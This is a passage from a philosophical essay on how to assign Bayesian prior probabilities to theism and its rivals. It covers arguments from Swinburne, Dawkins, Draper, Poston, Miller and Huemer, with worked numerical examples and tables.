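Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, notes that Sober reached a similarly negative conclusion. Bradley (2018), in *Philosophers Should Prefer Simpler Theories*, replies that Huemer's arguments for simplicity in science also apply in philosophy. The dispute about God also differs from the one about physicalism, because physicalists and dualists agree that there are minds and bodies and disagree about how they are related, whereas theists believe in a being that naturalists reject. The argument about numbers of things therefore fits the dispute about God better, but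 the table shows that it settles little.

### Is God too complex?

Richard Dawkins objects that a God who controls every electron and follows billions of people's thoughts at once can't be simple, and would need an explanation too. Dawkins (2023), in *Whatever “Divine Simplicity” means to Theologians*, insists that Swinburne means simplicity in the scientific sense, not the theological doctrine that God has no parts.

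*Richard Dawkins on the “simplicity” of God* (2023), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, quotes Dawkins's definition of a thing's complexity as the smallest number of words, or strictly bits, needed to describe it. By this measure, a centipede is simpler than a lobster because one can describe a single middle segment and then write "repeat", whereas most of a lobster's segments differ.

Miller replies that a complex God would not make theism a complex theory. Newton's laws are simple, though they have many complicated consequences. A theory's simplicity depends on how much it treats as basic. Miller adds that much of a brain's complexity is physical, and God has no physical parts. Swinburne argues that God's beliefs are not separate items either. Someone who looks out of a window acquires countless beliefs at once, in a single state of awareness, and can then pick out particular ones.

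The comparison with Newton is imperfect because God's knowledge is part of God, whereas the paths of the planets are consequences of Newton's laws and not part of them. Swinburne's account partly answers this. His God knows all necessary truths and everything about the past, but not his own future free choices, so before creation there would have been no facts about particular electrons for God to know. "Every possible world" is also a short description, like "repeat" for the centipede.

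To predict our world, however, a theist must also say which possible world God would choose, and the short description leaves that out. Adding it raises the likelihood but lowers the prior, as with the demon who prefers a particular sequence of coin tosses. Dawkins's objection therefore shows that a short statement of theism explains less than it may seem to, not that theism has a low prior.

### Familiar properties

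Swinburne counts ease of observation as part of simplicity, partly to explain why "green" is better than "grue". Poston objects that easily observed properties make a theory easier to check but no more likely to be true. Poston also objects that God has no shape, colour or location, so this criterion makes a theory with only observable physical things simpler than theism.

Swinburne's 2010 paper answers the second point better than the first. It counts properties that we know through experience in general, and everyone knows firsthand what it is to have a power, hold a belief or make a choice. But Swinburne grants that God is a "person" only in a somewhat extended sense, and he still needs a reason to think that properties familiar to humans are more likely to belong to the cause of the universe.

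### Are infinite degrees simpler than finite ones?

Swinburne compares an unlimited God to a particle with zero mass or infinite velocity, which he thinks is simpler than one with a particular finite value. One of his arguments is that we can understand infinity without understanding a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰. The philosopher Jeremy Gwiazda replies that we can also understand a googolplex without understanding infinity, and Miller agrees.

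Swinburne could say instead that God's power has zero limits, since zero is a simple number. But Miller points out that power seems more natural to measure than lack of power. Switching between the two measures also brings back the problem of the cube factory, where length and volume gave different probabilities.

Swinburne also appeals to history, noting that many medieval thinkers took the speed of light to be infinite. Gwiazda replies, as summarised on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), that Aristotle and Descartes preferred an infinite speed, but Empedocles, Francis Bacon and Galileo correctly preferred a finite one. Miller adds that scientists long assumed that the universe was infinitely old. The physicist Walther Nernst even thought that denying this would betray the foundations of science. The evidence now seems to support a finite age, so in both cases the infinite value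 was at most a reasonable starting point.

Gwiazda (2009), in *Richard Swinburne's argument to the simplicity of God via the infinite*, raises a different problem. Swinburne holds that nobody can be both perfectly free and fully omniscient, but if God's knowledge has limits, it may lack the simplicity of an unlimited property. Miller answers that a rule can cover a restricted subject and still have no exceptions, such as "everything God intends happens". The limits also do little harm to simplicity if they follow from God's other properties, as Swinburne says they do.

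Mark Wynn raises the difficulty Donahue recognised, that a designer could be limited in countless ways. Even if an unlimited designer is more probable than any particular limited one, it may be less probable than a limited designer of some kind.

Miller responds with an analogy to physicists' belief that all protons have the same charge. Suppose that there were only a million protons, and physicists had tested a thousand without finding an exception. The hypothesis that exactly one proton differs would fit this evidence almost as well, and it would have a million versions, one for each proton. To be 90 per cent sure that there is no exception rather than one, a physicist must give the universal law a prior about nine million times that of each version. Miller infers that a hypothesis without exceptions can be more probable than a great many alternatives combined. Likewise, a God who can do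 everything would be far more probable than one who can do everything except scratch his left ear.

The proton analogy is a good reply to the idea that numerous alternatives are always more probable together than a single hypothesis. It works best against gods with arbitrary gaps in their powers. It is weaker against a god with one principled limit, such as a god who can rearrange matter but can't create it, because the law about protons has no exceptions and yet assigns each proton a finite charge. The analogy also compares theism only with other views about gods, so it gives theism no advantage over naturalism.

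### Description length

Some mathematicians and computer scientists measure simplicity without relying on judgments about entities or kinds. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov independently proposed measuring the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A very short program can print a million alternating 0s and 1s, but a program that prints a million random digits must usually contain most of the information in them.

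Solomonoff used this idea to assign priors. In the standard version, a program *n* bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a 10-bit program is 1,024 times as probable as a 20-bit one. The weights sum to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Anyone can design a language with a very short command for a favourite hypothesis, just as a speaker of English can introduce the word "grue". But by a theorem, for any two general-purpose languages, the shortest programs for the same string differ in length by at most a number of bits that is fixed for all strings, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

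This limit helps when there is a long stream of data, because the fixed number matters less as the data accumulate. But if the translator is 100 bits long, priors in the two languages can differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰. Ruth and Omar can't wait for enough further evidence to remove a difference that large.

Miller doubts that anyone can translate "God exists" into a programming language objectively. If we count letters, "God exists" is as simple as "Pan exists", and "Zeus exists" is one letter longer. At eight bits per letter, "Zeus exists" would be 256 times less probable than "Pan exists", only because the name is longer.

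The God of theism knows every mathematical truth, and logicians have proved that no program can answer every mathematical question correctly, so no program could behave as God would. A scheme that considers only programs would therefore exclude theism from the start. This is no argument against theists, who don't think that God is a program.

Alternatively, we could encode only the world that God would create. But if theism and naturalism predict the same world, the same program encodes both predictions, and its length can't favour either theory. Naturalism is also hard to encode, because a program that prints the history of the physical world prints the same thing whether or not anything else exists.

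### A ranking, a rough size or a number

Simplicity supports a ranking when two views are otherwise alike. One god is simpler than five, and a God with unlimited power is simpler than one whose power has an arbitrary gap. When the views are as different as theism and naturalism, the ranking depends on what we count. In *The intrinsic probability of theism*, Miller says that atheism appears more parsimonious than theism because it posits fewer things and fewer kinds of things. Swinburne compares first causes and judges theism simpler.

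Even if people agreed on how to rank hypotheses by simplicity, most of the question of what priors to assign would remain open. Suppose Ruth and Omar agree that naturalism is simpler than theism, and that theism is its only rival. Ruth could give naturalism a prior of 0.51 and Omar could give it 0.99, and both priors would fit this ranking. If the evidence is 10 times as probable under theism as under naturalism, Ruth's posterior for naturalism is 0.09 and Omar's is 0.91.

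Defenders of simplicity sometimes claim only a rough size for a prior. In *Is theism a simple hypothesis?*, Miller concludes that theism's prior is high enough to make arguments from evidence worth pursuing. That is a reasonable reply to someone who dismisses theism before looking at the evidence, but it doesn't set a lower limit that an opponent has to accept. Ostrowick (2017), in a thesis on Swinburne's arguments, finds that simplicity can't fix the priors that Swinburne needs. Naturalists face the same difficulty, because "naturalism is simpler" doesn't imply a prior of 0.5, 0.9 or any other figure. Paul Draper replaces Swinburne's criterion with modesty and coherence, while Poston tries to limit the number of serious world views by asking which have the structure of a good explanation.

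## Dividing probability among world views

Simplicity gives Ruth and Omar at most a ranking of hypotheses, so they might use symmetry to get numerical priors. If two hypotheses are equally good before any evidence, they should have equal priors, but such hypotheses are hard to find.

### Half for theism, half for its negation

The quickest proposal divides probability equally between theism and its negation. Stephen Unwin, a risk consultant, did this in a popular 2003 book. Michael Shermer reports that Unwin started at 50 per cent because that represents "maximum ignorance", then applied a modified form of Bayes' theorem. According to Harvard's blog *On The Fringe*, Unwin calculated a 67 per cent probability that God exists, and Richard Dawkins got 2 per cent with the same method. Unwin's result implies a likelihood ratio of about 2 in favour of theism. If Dawkins also started at 50 per cent,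 his result implies a ratio of about 49 against it.

Poston thinks it is a mistake to start by dividing probability evenly between theism and its negation. Suppose we know only that a die has six sides, with one to six pips. It will either land on 1 or not, but we shouldn't conclude that the probability of a 1 is 1/2, because "not 1" covers five other results. The negation of theism likewise covers many hypotheses. Poston allows an even division only when we have a firm grasp of the separate alternatives and no reason to think any of them is more likely than the others.

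The half-and-half rule also leads to the contradiction in Keynes's book cover example. If theism gets probability 1/2 because it is either true or false, so do naturalism and axiarchism (the view that goodness explains the universe), but three incompatible views can't each have probability 1/2.

The die analogy doesn't prove that theism should have less than half the probability, though, because theism also has versions, such as a God who becomes incarnate and a God who never does. The number of rivals to theism depends on how finely one divides them, whereas a die has six faces however one describes it.

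### Draper's low-priors argument

Paul Draper, a philosopher at Purdue University, looks for two hypotheses that really are alike. On his account, a hypothesis's intrinsic probability depends on its modesty (how little it claims) and its coherence (how well its parts support one another). The blog post *The Prior Probabilities of Theism and Naturalism* (Sed Contra Philosophy, 2024) repeats his example of coherence. "All Asian ravens are black and all other ravens are black" is more coherent than "all Asian ravens are black and all other ravens are white", because learning that the Asian ravens are black makes it more likely that the others are too.

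Draper's entry on atheism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two views about where minds and matter came from. Source physicalism is the view that the physical world existed first and caused the mental world, while source idealism is the view that the mental world existed first and caused the physical world. Draper argues that these views are equally specific, posit the same things, and are equally elegant, coherent and intelligible. If Hume was right that people can discover causal relations only by observation, the disagreement about which world caused the other doesn't affect the views' intrinsic probabilities.

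At most one of the two views is true, so if they have equal priors, neither prior can be above 1/2. Both could be false, for instance if goodness produced minds and matter together, and any probability given to both being false would make their equal priors smaller.

Theism is one version of source idealism. It adds that a single mind created the physical world, and that this mind is omnipotent, omniscient, eternal and morally perfect. If any of these claims is false, theism is false. Draper concludes that theism is intrinsically many times less probable than source idealism, and therefore than source physicalism.

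Suppose, with invented numbers, that each source view has a prior of 0.4 and that theism has 5 per cent of source idealism's share. Theism's prior is then 0.02, and source physicalism is 20 times as probable. If someone finds the evidence evenly balanced between the two, the ratio stays at 20 to 1. Theism's posterior then can't exceed 1/21, or about 0.05, so they wouldn't be undecided about God.

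The argument makes theism improbable without making naturalism probable. As Draper points out, source physicalism can be many times as probable as theism and still be improbable, because other hypotheses may be more probable than both. Source physicalism is also not quite the same as naturalism, since it is compatible, for example, with a God who emerged from the physical world.

Welty objected to an earlier version of the argument, which used "supernaturalism" where the later version uses source idealism. He argued that if only minds and their ideas exist, theism could be true without there being a physical world for God to cause. Draper answers in *Draper’s Reply to Welty* that his definition covers this case, since it requires only that the mental world existed before any physical world and caused any that exists.

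### How much does theism add?

Draper's argument depends on how much of source idealism's probability goes to theism. Theism adds five claims about the source to source idealism. If each has a probability of 1/2 given the ones before it, theism has 1/32 of source idealism's probability. If each has a probability of 0.9 instead, theism has about 59 per cent of it, and source physicalism is only 1.7 times as probable as theism.

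The choice between these figures depends on the old dispute over whether some of God's attributes follow from others. Swinburne derives omniscience and goodness from unlimited power, which would make the later claims nearly certain given the earlier ones. According to Miller, Draper has argued that the unlimited attributes satisfy his criterion of coherence. Draper's case therefore depends mainly on modesty, especially on the step from some mind to one unlimited mind.

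The other premise is that the total evidence doesn't favour theism over source physicalism. Draper accepts that some general facts favour theism but says that its defenders leave out more specific facts about the same subjects. For example, consciousness is more likely if theism is true, but given that consciousness exists, its close dependence on the brain is more likely if minds came from matter. Religious experience may favour theism too, but many people never have it, and those who do usually already believed in God or lived among people who did. Fitelson and Sober made a similar point about reliable minds, where a fuller description of the evidence reversed the likelihood ratio.

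### Wilson's objection from fundamentality

Wilson (2018) argues in *Fundamentality and the prior probability of theism* that, given considerations about what is fundamental, Draper has more work to do before he can claim that the two source views are equally probable.

One way to develop the worry is to assume that only fundamental things count against a theory's simplicity. Both source views posit minds and matter, so they are equally simple if everything counts. But if minds consist entirely of matter, only matter is fundamental. Source physicalism allows this, and source idealism rules it out, since a mind made of matter could not have existed before all matter. Source idealism does allow matter to consist of something mental. The symmetry therefore holds only if, before any evidence, it is as probable that minds could make up matter as that matter could make up minds. Some philosophers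 think one of these is impossible, but they disagree about which.

The objection weakens Draper's conclusion about theism only to a limited extent. If source idealism has a prior of 0.6 and source physicalism a prior of 0.2, and theism still has 5 per cent of source idealism's probability, then theism's prior is 0.03. Source physicalism remains nearly seven times as probable as theism. An unequal split helps theism greatly only if theism already has a large share of source idealism's probability.

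### The bound from aesthetic deism

Draper's other argument compares theism with aesthetic deism, whose creator differs from God only in caring more about beauty or a good story than about the welfare of creatures. He argues that aesthetic deism has at least as high an intrinsic probability as theism. If the two views can't both be true, their probabilities sum to at most 1, so theism's prior can't exceed 1/2.

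Evidence can lower this ceiling. Draper thinks the world's mixture of benefit and harm strongly favours aesthetic deism over theism, because a good story usually contains a struggle between good and evil. He also thinks the rest of the evidence doesn't favour theism. If the evidence as a whole favours aesthetic deism by 10 to 1, theism's posterior is at most 1/11, or about 0.09. This calculation requires only one assumption about priors, that the two views start equal.

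Miller points out that the bound also requires the two views to be incompatible, which Draper doesn't state and Miller finds questionable. If aesthetic deism meant only that God cares about beauty, a morally perfect God might fit it, and the two views could overlap and each have a prior of 0.6. Draper's encyclopedia definition is stricter, since its deity ranks aesthetic goods above moral ones. A morally perfect being presumably wouldn't do this, so the stricter definition removes most of the overlap.

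Swinburne would dispute that the two views have equal priors. He assumes that knowing what is good brings a desire to do it, so in his view aesthetic deism has to posit an extra desire that interferes with this one. Draper rejects the assumption. Whether the priors are equal therefore depends on a question about motivation that evidence about the universe will not answer.

Draper develops both strategies in *Atheism and the Problem of Evil* (Oxford University Press, 2025). exapologist's *Draper's Long-Awaited Book on the Problem of Evil* (2025) reprints the publisher's description. The target is now "core theism", the view that an omnipotent, omniscient and loving agent created the cosmos. The argument from evidence still uses a form of deism. The argument from priors, for which Schweitzer Online lists a chapter called "Decisive Priors", compares core theism with a view called "anaxiarchism".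 Judging by its name, anaxiarchism seems to deny that value governs reality, which would be a different starting division from the one between mind and matter.

### Poston's three world views

Poston tries to show that theism has few serious rivals. His test is whether a theory of everything contains a finite limit that nothing explains. When physicists measure the strength of a force, they look for some deeper reason why it has that strength and no other. A theory of everything has nothing deeper to appeal to, so Poston thinks its basic quantities should be either zero or unlimited. He finds three views that pass:

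- Theism: one being with unlimited power to act on its intentions is behind everything else.
- Naturalism: there are only substances without purposes or values, and laws that govern how they change.
- Axiarchism: an impersonal principle of value is behind everything else.

Poston takes only one form of naturalism seriously, an eternal reality of many worlds in which every possibility occurs somewhere. If there were a single universe, the strength of the strong nuclear force would be a brute fact, even though stars could not make carbon and oxygen unless it lay within a very narrow range. Poston finds such a brute fact utterly implausible.

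He fits many religious traditions into the same scheme. Theravada and Zen Buddhism count as naturalism, Taoism and the impersonal forms of Hinduism as axiarchism, and the personal forms of Hinduism as theism. He excludes Greek and Norse polytheism because nothing would explain why there were exactly that many gods with exactly those powers. He also excludes Zoroastrian dualism, whose evil spirit, Angra Mainyu, is eternal and uncreated but has limited knowledge.

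Three views remain, and Poston gives each a prior of 1/3. He admits that he may have missed some. If there were ten plausible views, theism would have a prior of 1/10, which he still considers robust.

This is also Poston's answer to Draper. Theism is a specific version of source idealism, but the other versions posit minds with unexplained limits, such as two finite minds that made the world together. Poston therefore gives theism "the lion's share" of source idealism's probability. In the invented example, theism's prior would rise from 0.02 towards 0.4. In his view, the controversial claims about morality don't lower this prior, because they are necessary truths if they are true at all. Source physicalism narrows in the same way to its many-worlds version, so neither side gains an advantage from its prior.

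### Are unexplained limits so improbable?

Poston argues that if we spread probability evenly over all the limits a being like Angra Mainyu might have had, the probability that this being exists is zero. That may be true of a being with one exact degree of knowledge. But "some limited mind made the world" could keep a large share of the probability even if each exact limit has none, as with the points on Huemer's dartboard. To exclude limited minds as a class, Poston also needs to claim that reality is unlikely to contain unexplained limits. Someone who doubts that we should expect reality to be explicable will not accept that claim.

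*The (Overwhelming) Improbability of Classical (and Christian) Theism* makes the opposite count. It rates polytheism, as a catch-all for every view with several gods, above monotheism, and it adds that slightly altering God's attributes yields infinitely many alternative single gods. If each had an equal share of the probability, theism would have almost none. Miller considers Lataster and Philipse's similar argument from the number of possible polytheisms and says that Saward's reply is decisive.

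Another difficulty is that unlimited power might be impossible. Huemer suggests in *The Probability of God* that there may be greater and greater amounts of power but no infinite amount, just as an object can travel at any finite speed but not infinitely fast. He asks where an object would end up if it moved infinitely fast for one second. Sed Contra Philosophy, by contrast, holds that a world with one infinitely fast particle is more probable than a world with one particle at some finite speed. If Huemer's suggestion is right, a preference for limitless quantities can lead to an impossible hypothesis.

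Naturalists can also object to the version of their view that Poston allows. Carrier, a critic of theism, says that the paper never correctly describes any relevant form of naturalism. Many naturalists believe in one universe and accept that its basic features have no explanation. Sed Contra Philosophy argues that naturalists who believe in one universe are left with unexplained limits, while those who believe in every possible universe are left with a reality that has no uniformity, which makes their theory incoherent in Draper's sense. Naturalists could answer that "every possibility occurs" is a perfectly uniform rule, however varied the worlds it covers. Miller's defence of theism used the same distinction between a simple theory and its complicated consequences.

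### The order of the questions

Poston restricts the principle of indifference to cases where we understand the relevant explanatory factors, and he thinks dividing probability among world views is such a case. We ask whether the basic explanatory power is the intentional power of an agent and, if it isn't, whether it is a power of value. He says no other way of dividing the views produces inconsistent probabilities.

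His own two questions seem to produce one. If the answers to each question are equally probable, theism gets 1/2, and axiarchism and naturalism share the other half. One could instead begin by asking whether goodness helps explain why the universe exists. Theists and axiarchists both say it does, so naturalism gets 1/2, and theism and axiarchism share the other half. The table applies each division to Ruth and Omar's evidence, which favours naturalism by 2 to 1.

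| How one divides the views | Prior for theism | Prior for naturalism | Posterior for naturalism |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three at once | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.50 |
| Agent or not, then value or not | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.40 |
| Value or not, then agent or not | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.67 |

Ruth's original posterior of two thirds is the last of these, and a division by agency would make naturalism less likely than not. Smithson found the same problem with dividing laws of nature into kinds. Poston can reply that the three views are equally good explanations and that the order of the questions is only a way of presenting them. That seems the natural reading, but it depends on his judgment that the views are equally good, which doesn't follow from the questions themselves.

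### How much the choice matters

Suppose the evidence favours theism over its negation by 10 to 1. Treating this ratio as fixed is a simplification, because the probability of the evidence if theism is false depends on how one divides prior probability among theism's rivals.

| Prior for theism | Source of the prior | Posterior if L = 10 | Ratio that L must exceed to make theism more probable than not |
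|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | Theism or its negation | 0.91 | 1 |
| 1/3 | Poston's three views | 0.83 | 2 |
| 1/10 | Ten plausible views | 0.53 | 9 |
| 0.02 | Invented figure for Draper's argument | 0.17 | 49 |

Lowering the prior for theism from 1/2 to 1/3 hardly matters here, but lowering it from 1/3 to 0.02 changes whether a person should believe in God on this evidence. Poston says that it makes no difference to the Bayesian project whether the priors are around a third, a tenth or a hundredth. That is right if the project is to show that evidence is worth collecting. But a prior of a hundredth would give a posterior of 0.09, so the choice does matter if the project is to find out whether theism is probable.

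### Whether anything exists

Priors of this kind also depend on what one takes as given. Poston starts from the fact that something exists. Miller takes Draper's comparison to start from slightly more, the fact that physical and mental states exist.

Swinburne takes nothing empirical as given, and he thinks it overwhelmingly probable, before any evidence, that there would be nothing at all. Gwiazda had asked him for a set of numbers that obeyed the axioms and still made God's existence more probable than not. Swinburne (2011), in *Gwiazda on the Bayesian argument for God*, offers some possible values:

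- Theism has a prior of 0.01.
- The best rival explanation of a world like ours has 0.0005, another has 0.00001, and a third has a very small number.
- A different kind of world, without gods, has 0.005.

Nearly all the rest, about 0.98, goes to the possibility that nothing exists. He puts the probability of the world's general features at 1/2 if God exists and at 1 on each of the rival explanations. The posterior for theism is then

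$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.5}{0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.0005 + 0.00001} \approx 0.91$$

So a prior of 0.01 leads to the same posterior as a prior of 1/2 did in the table. On these values, the fact that something exists already raises the probability of theism from 0.01 to about 0.64. The result depends on theism starting out 20 times as probable as its best rival, a ratio that comes from Swinburne's judgments of simplicity. The numbers prove that his position is consistent, which Gwiazda had doubted.

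The calculation does not depend on the probability that nothing exists, which helps because philosophers disagree widely about it. Van Inwagen argued that this probability is 0, and Norton criticised his argument.

### Which partition would Huemer's proviso choose?

Huemer's Explanatory Priority Proviso assigns equal probability to the most basic alternatives. The following application to world views is an inference from that rule, and Huemer might not accept it.

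A shirt is red because it is scarlet. Similarly, "a mind produced the world" would be true because some particular mind produced it, and "theism is false" would be true because of whatever the first cause was instead. Specific hypotheses about the first cause are therefore more basic than general ones. This counts against giving theism and its negation a probability of one half each. It also gives no support to an even split between source physicalism and source idealism, which Draper has to defend by appeal to modesty and coherence alone.

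There are infinitely many possible limited minds and infinitely many possible first states of matter. If we spread probability evenly over all of these and the God of theism, theism gets a share of 0, and so does each specific form of naturalism. To find naturalism's total share, we would need a way to measure one infinite set of possibilities against another, and different measures give different answers, as in the cube factory example.

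A follower of Poston could reserve a share of probability for an unlimited mind as a special kind of first cause, much as Huemer reserved one for strict laws. But Huemer could test his division against clear intuitions about runs of A's, and people have no comparable intuitions about first causes. The proviso gives a reason to reject the half-and-half prior but doesn't determine what should replace it.

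### Huemer's view of the probability of God

Huemer wrote about the subject in June 2025, after Matthew Adelstein debated Matt Dillahunty and argued for God's existence. Astral Codex Ten's *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate* describes a revival of the online arguments about God of the early 2000s, in which Adelstein, better known online as Bentham's Bulldog, has taken part. Adelstein suggested that God's prior probability was not too low and that the evidence raised it above 50 per cent. Huemer thinks his own prior and posterior are both lower than Adelstein's.

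He regards fine-tuning as a reasonable argument for an intelligent designer, but he thinks that any designer would not be all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good. His position is similar in structure to Draper's. Someone who gave a designer a probability of 0.6, and thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the designer was perfect, would give God a probability of 0.06. On Poston's view, most of the 0.6 should go to God instead.

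The probability axioms don't determine how much less probable a perfect designer is than a designer of some kind, and Huemer concedes that nobody has a good general account of priors that would. But his own argument against subjective Bayesians implies that his lower estimate is merely a report of his starting point unless some constraint on priors favours it over Adelstein's.
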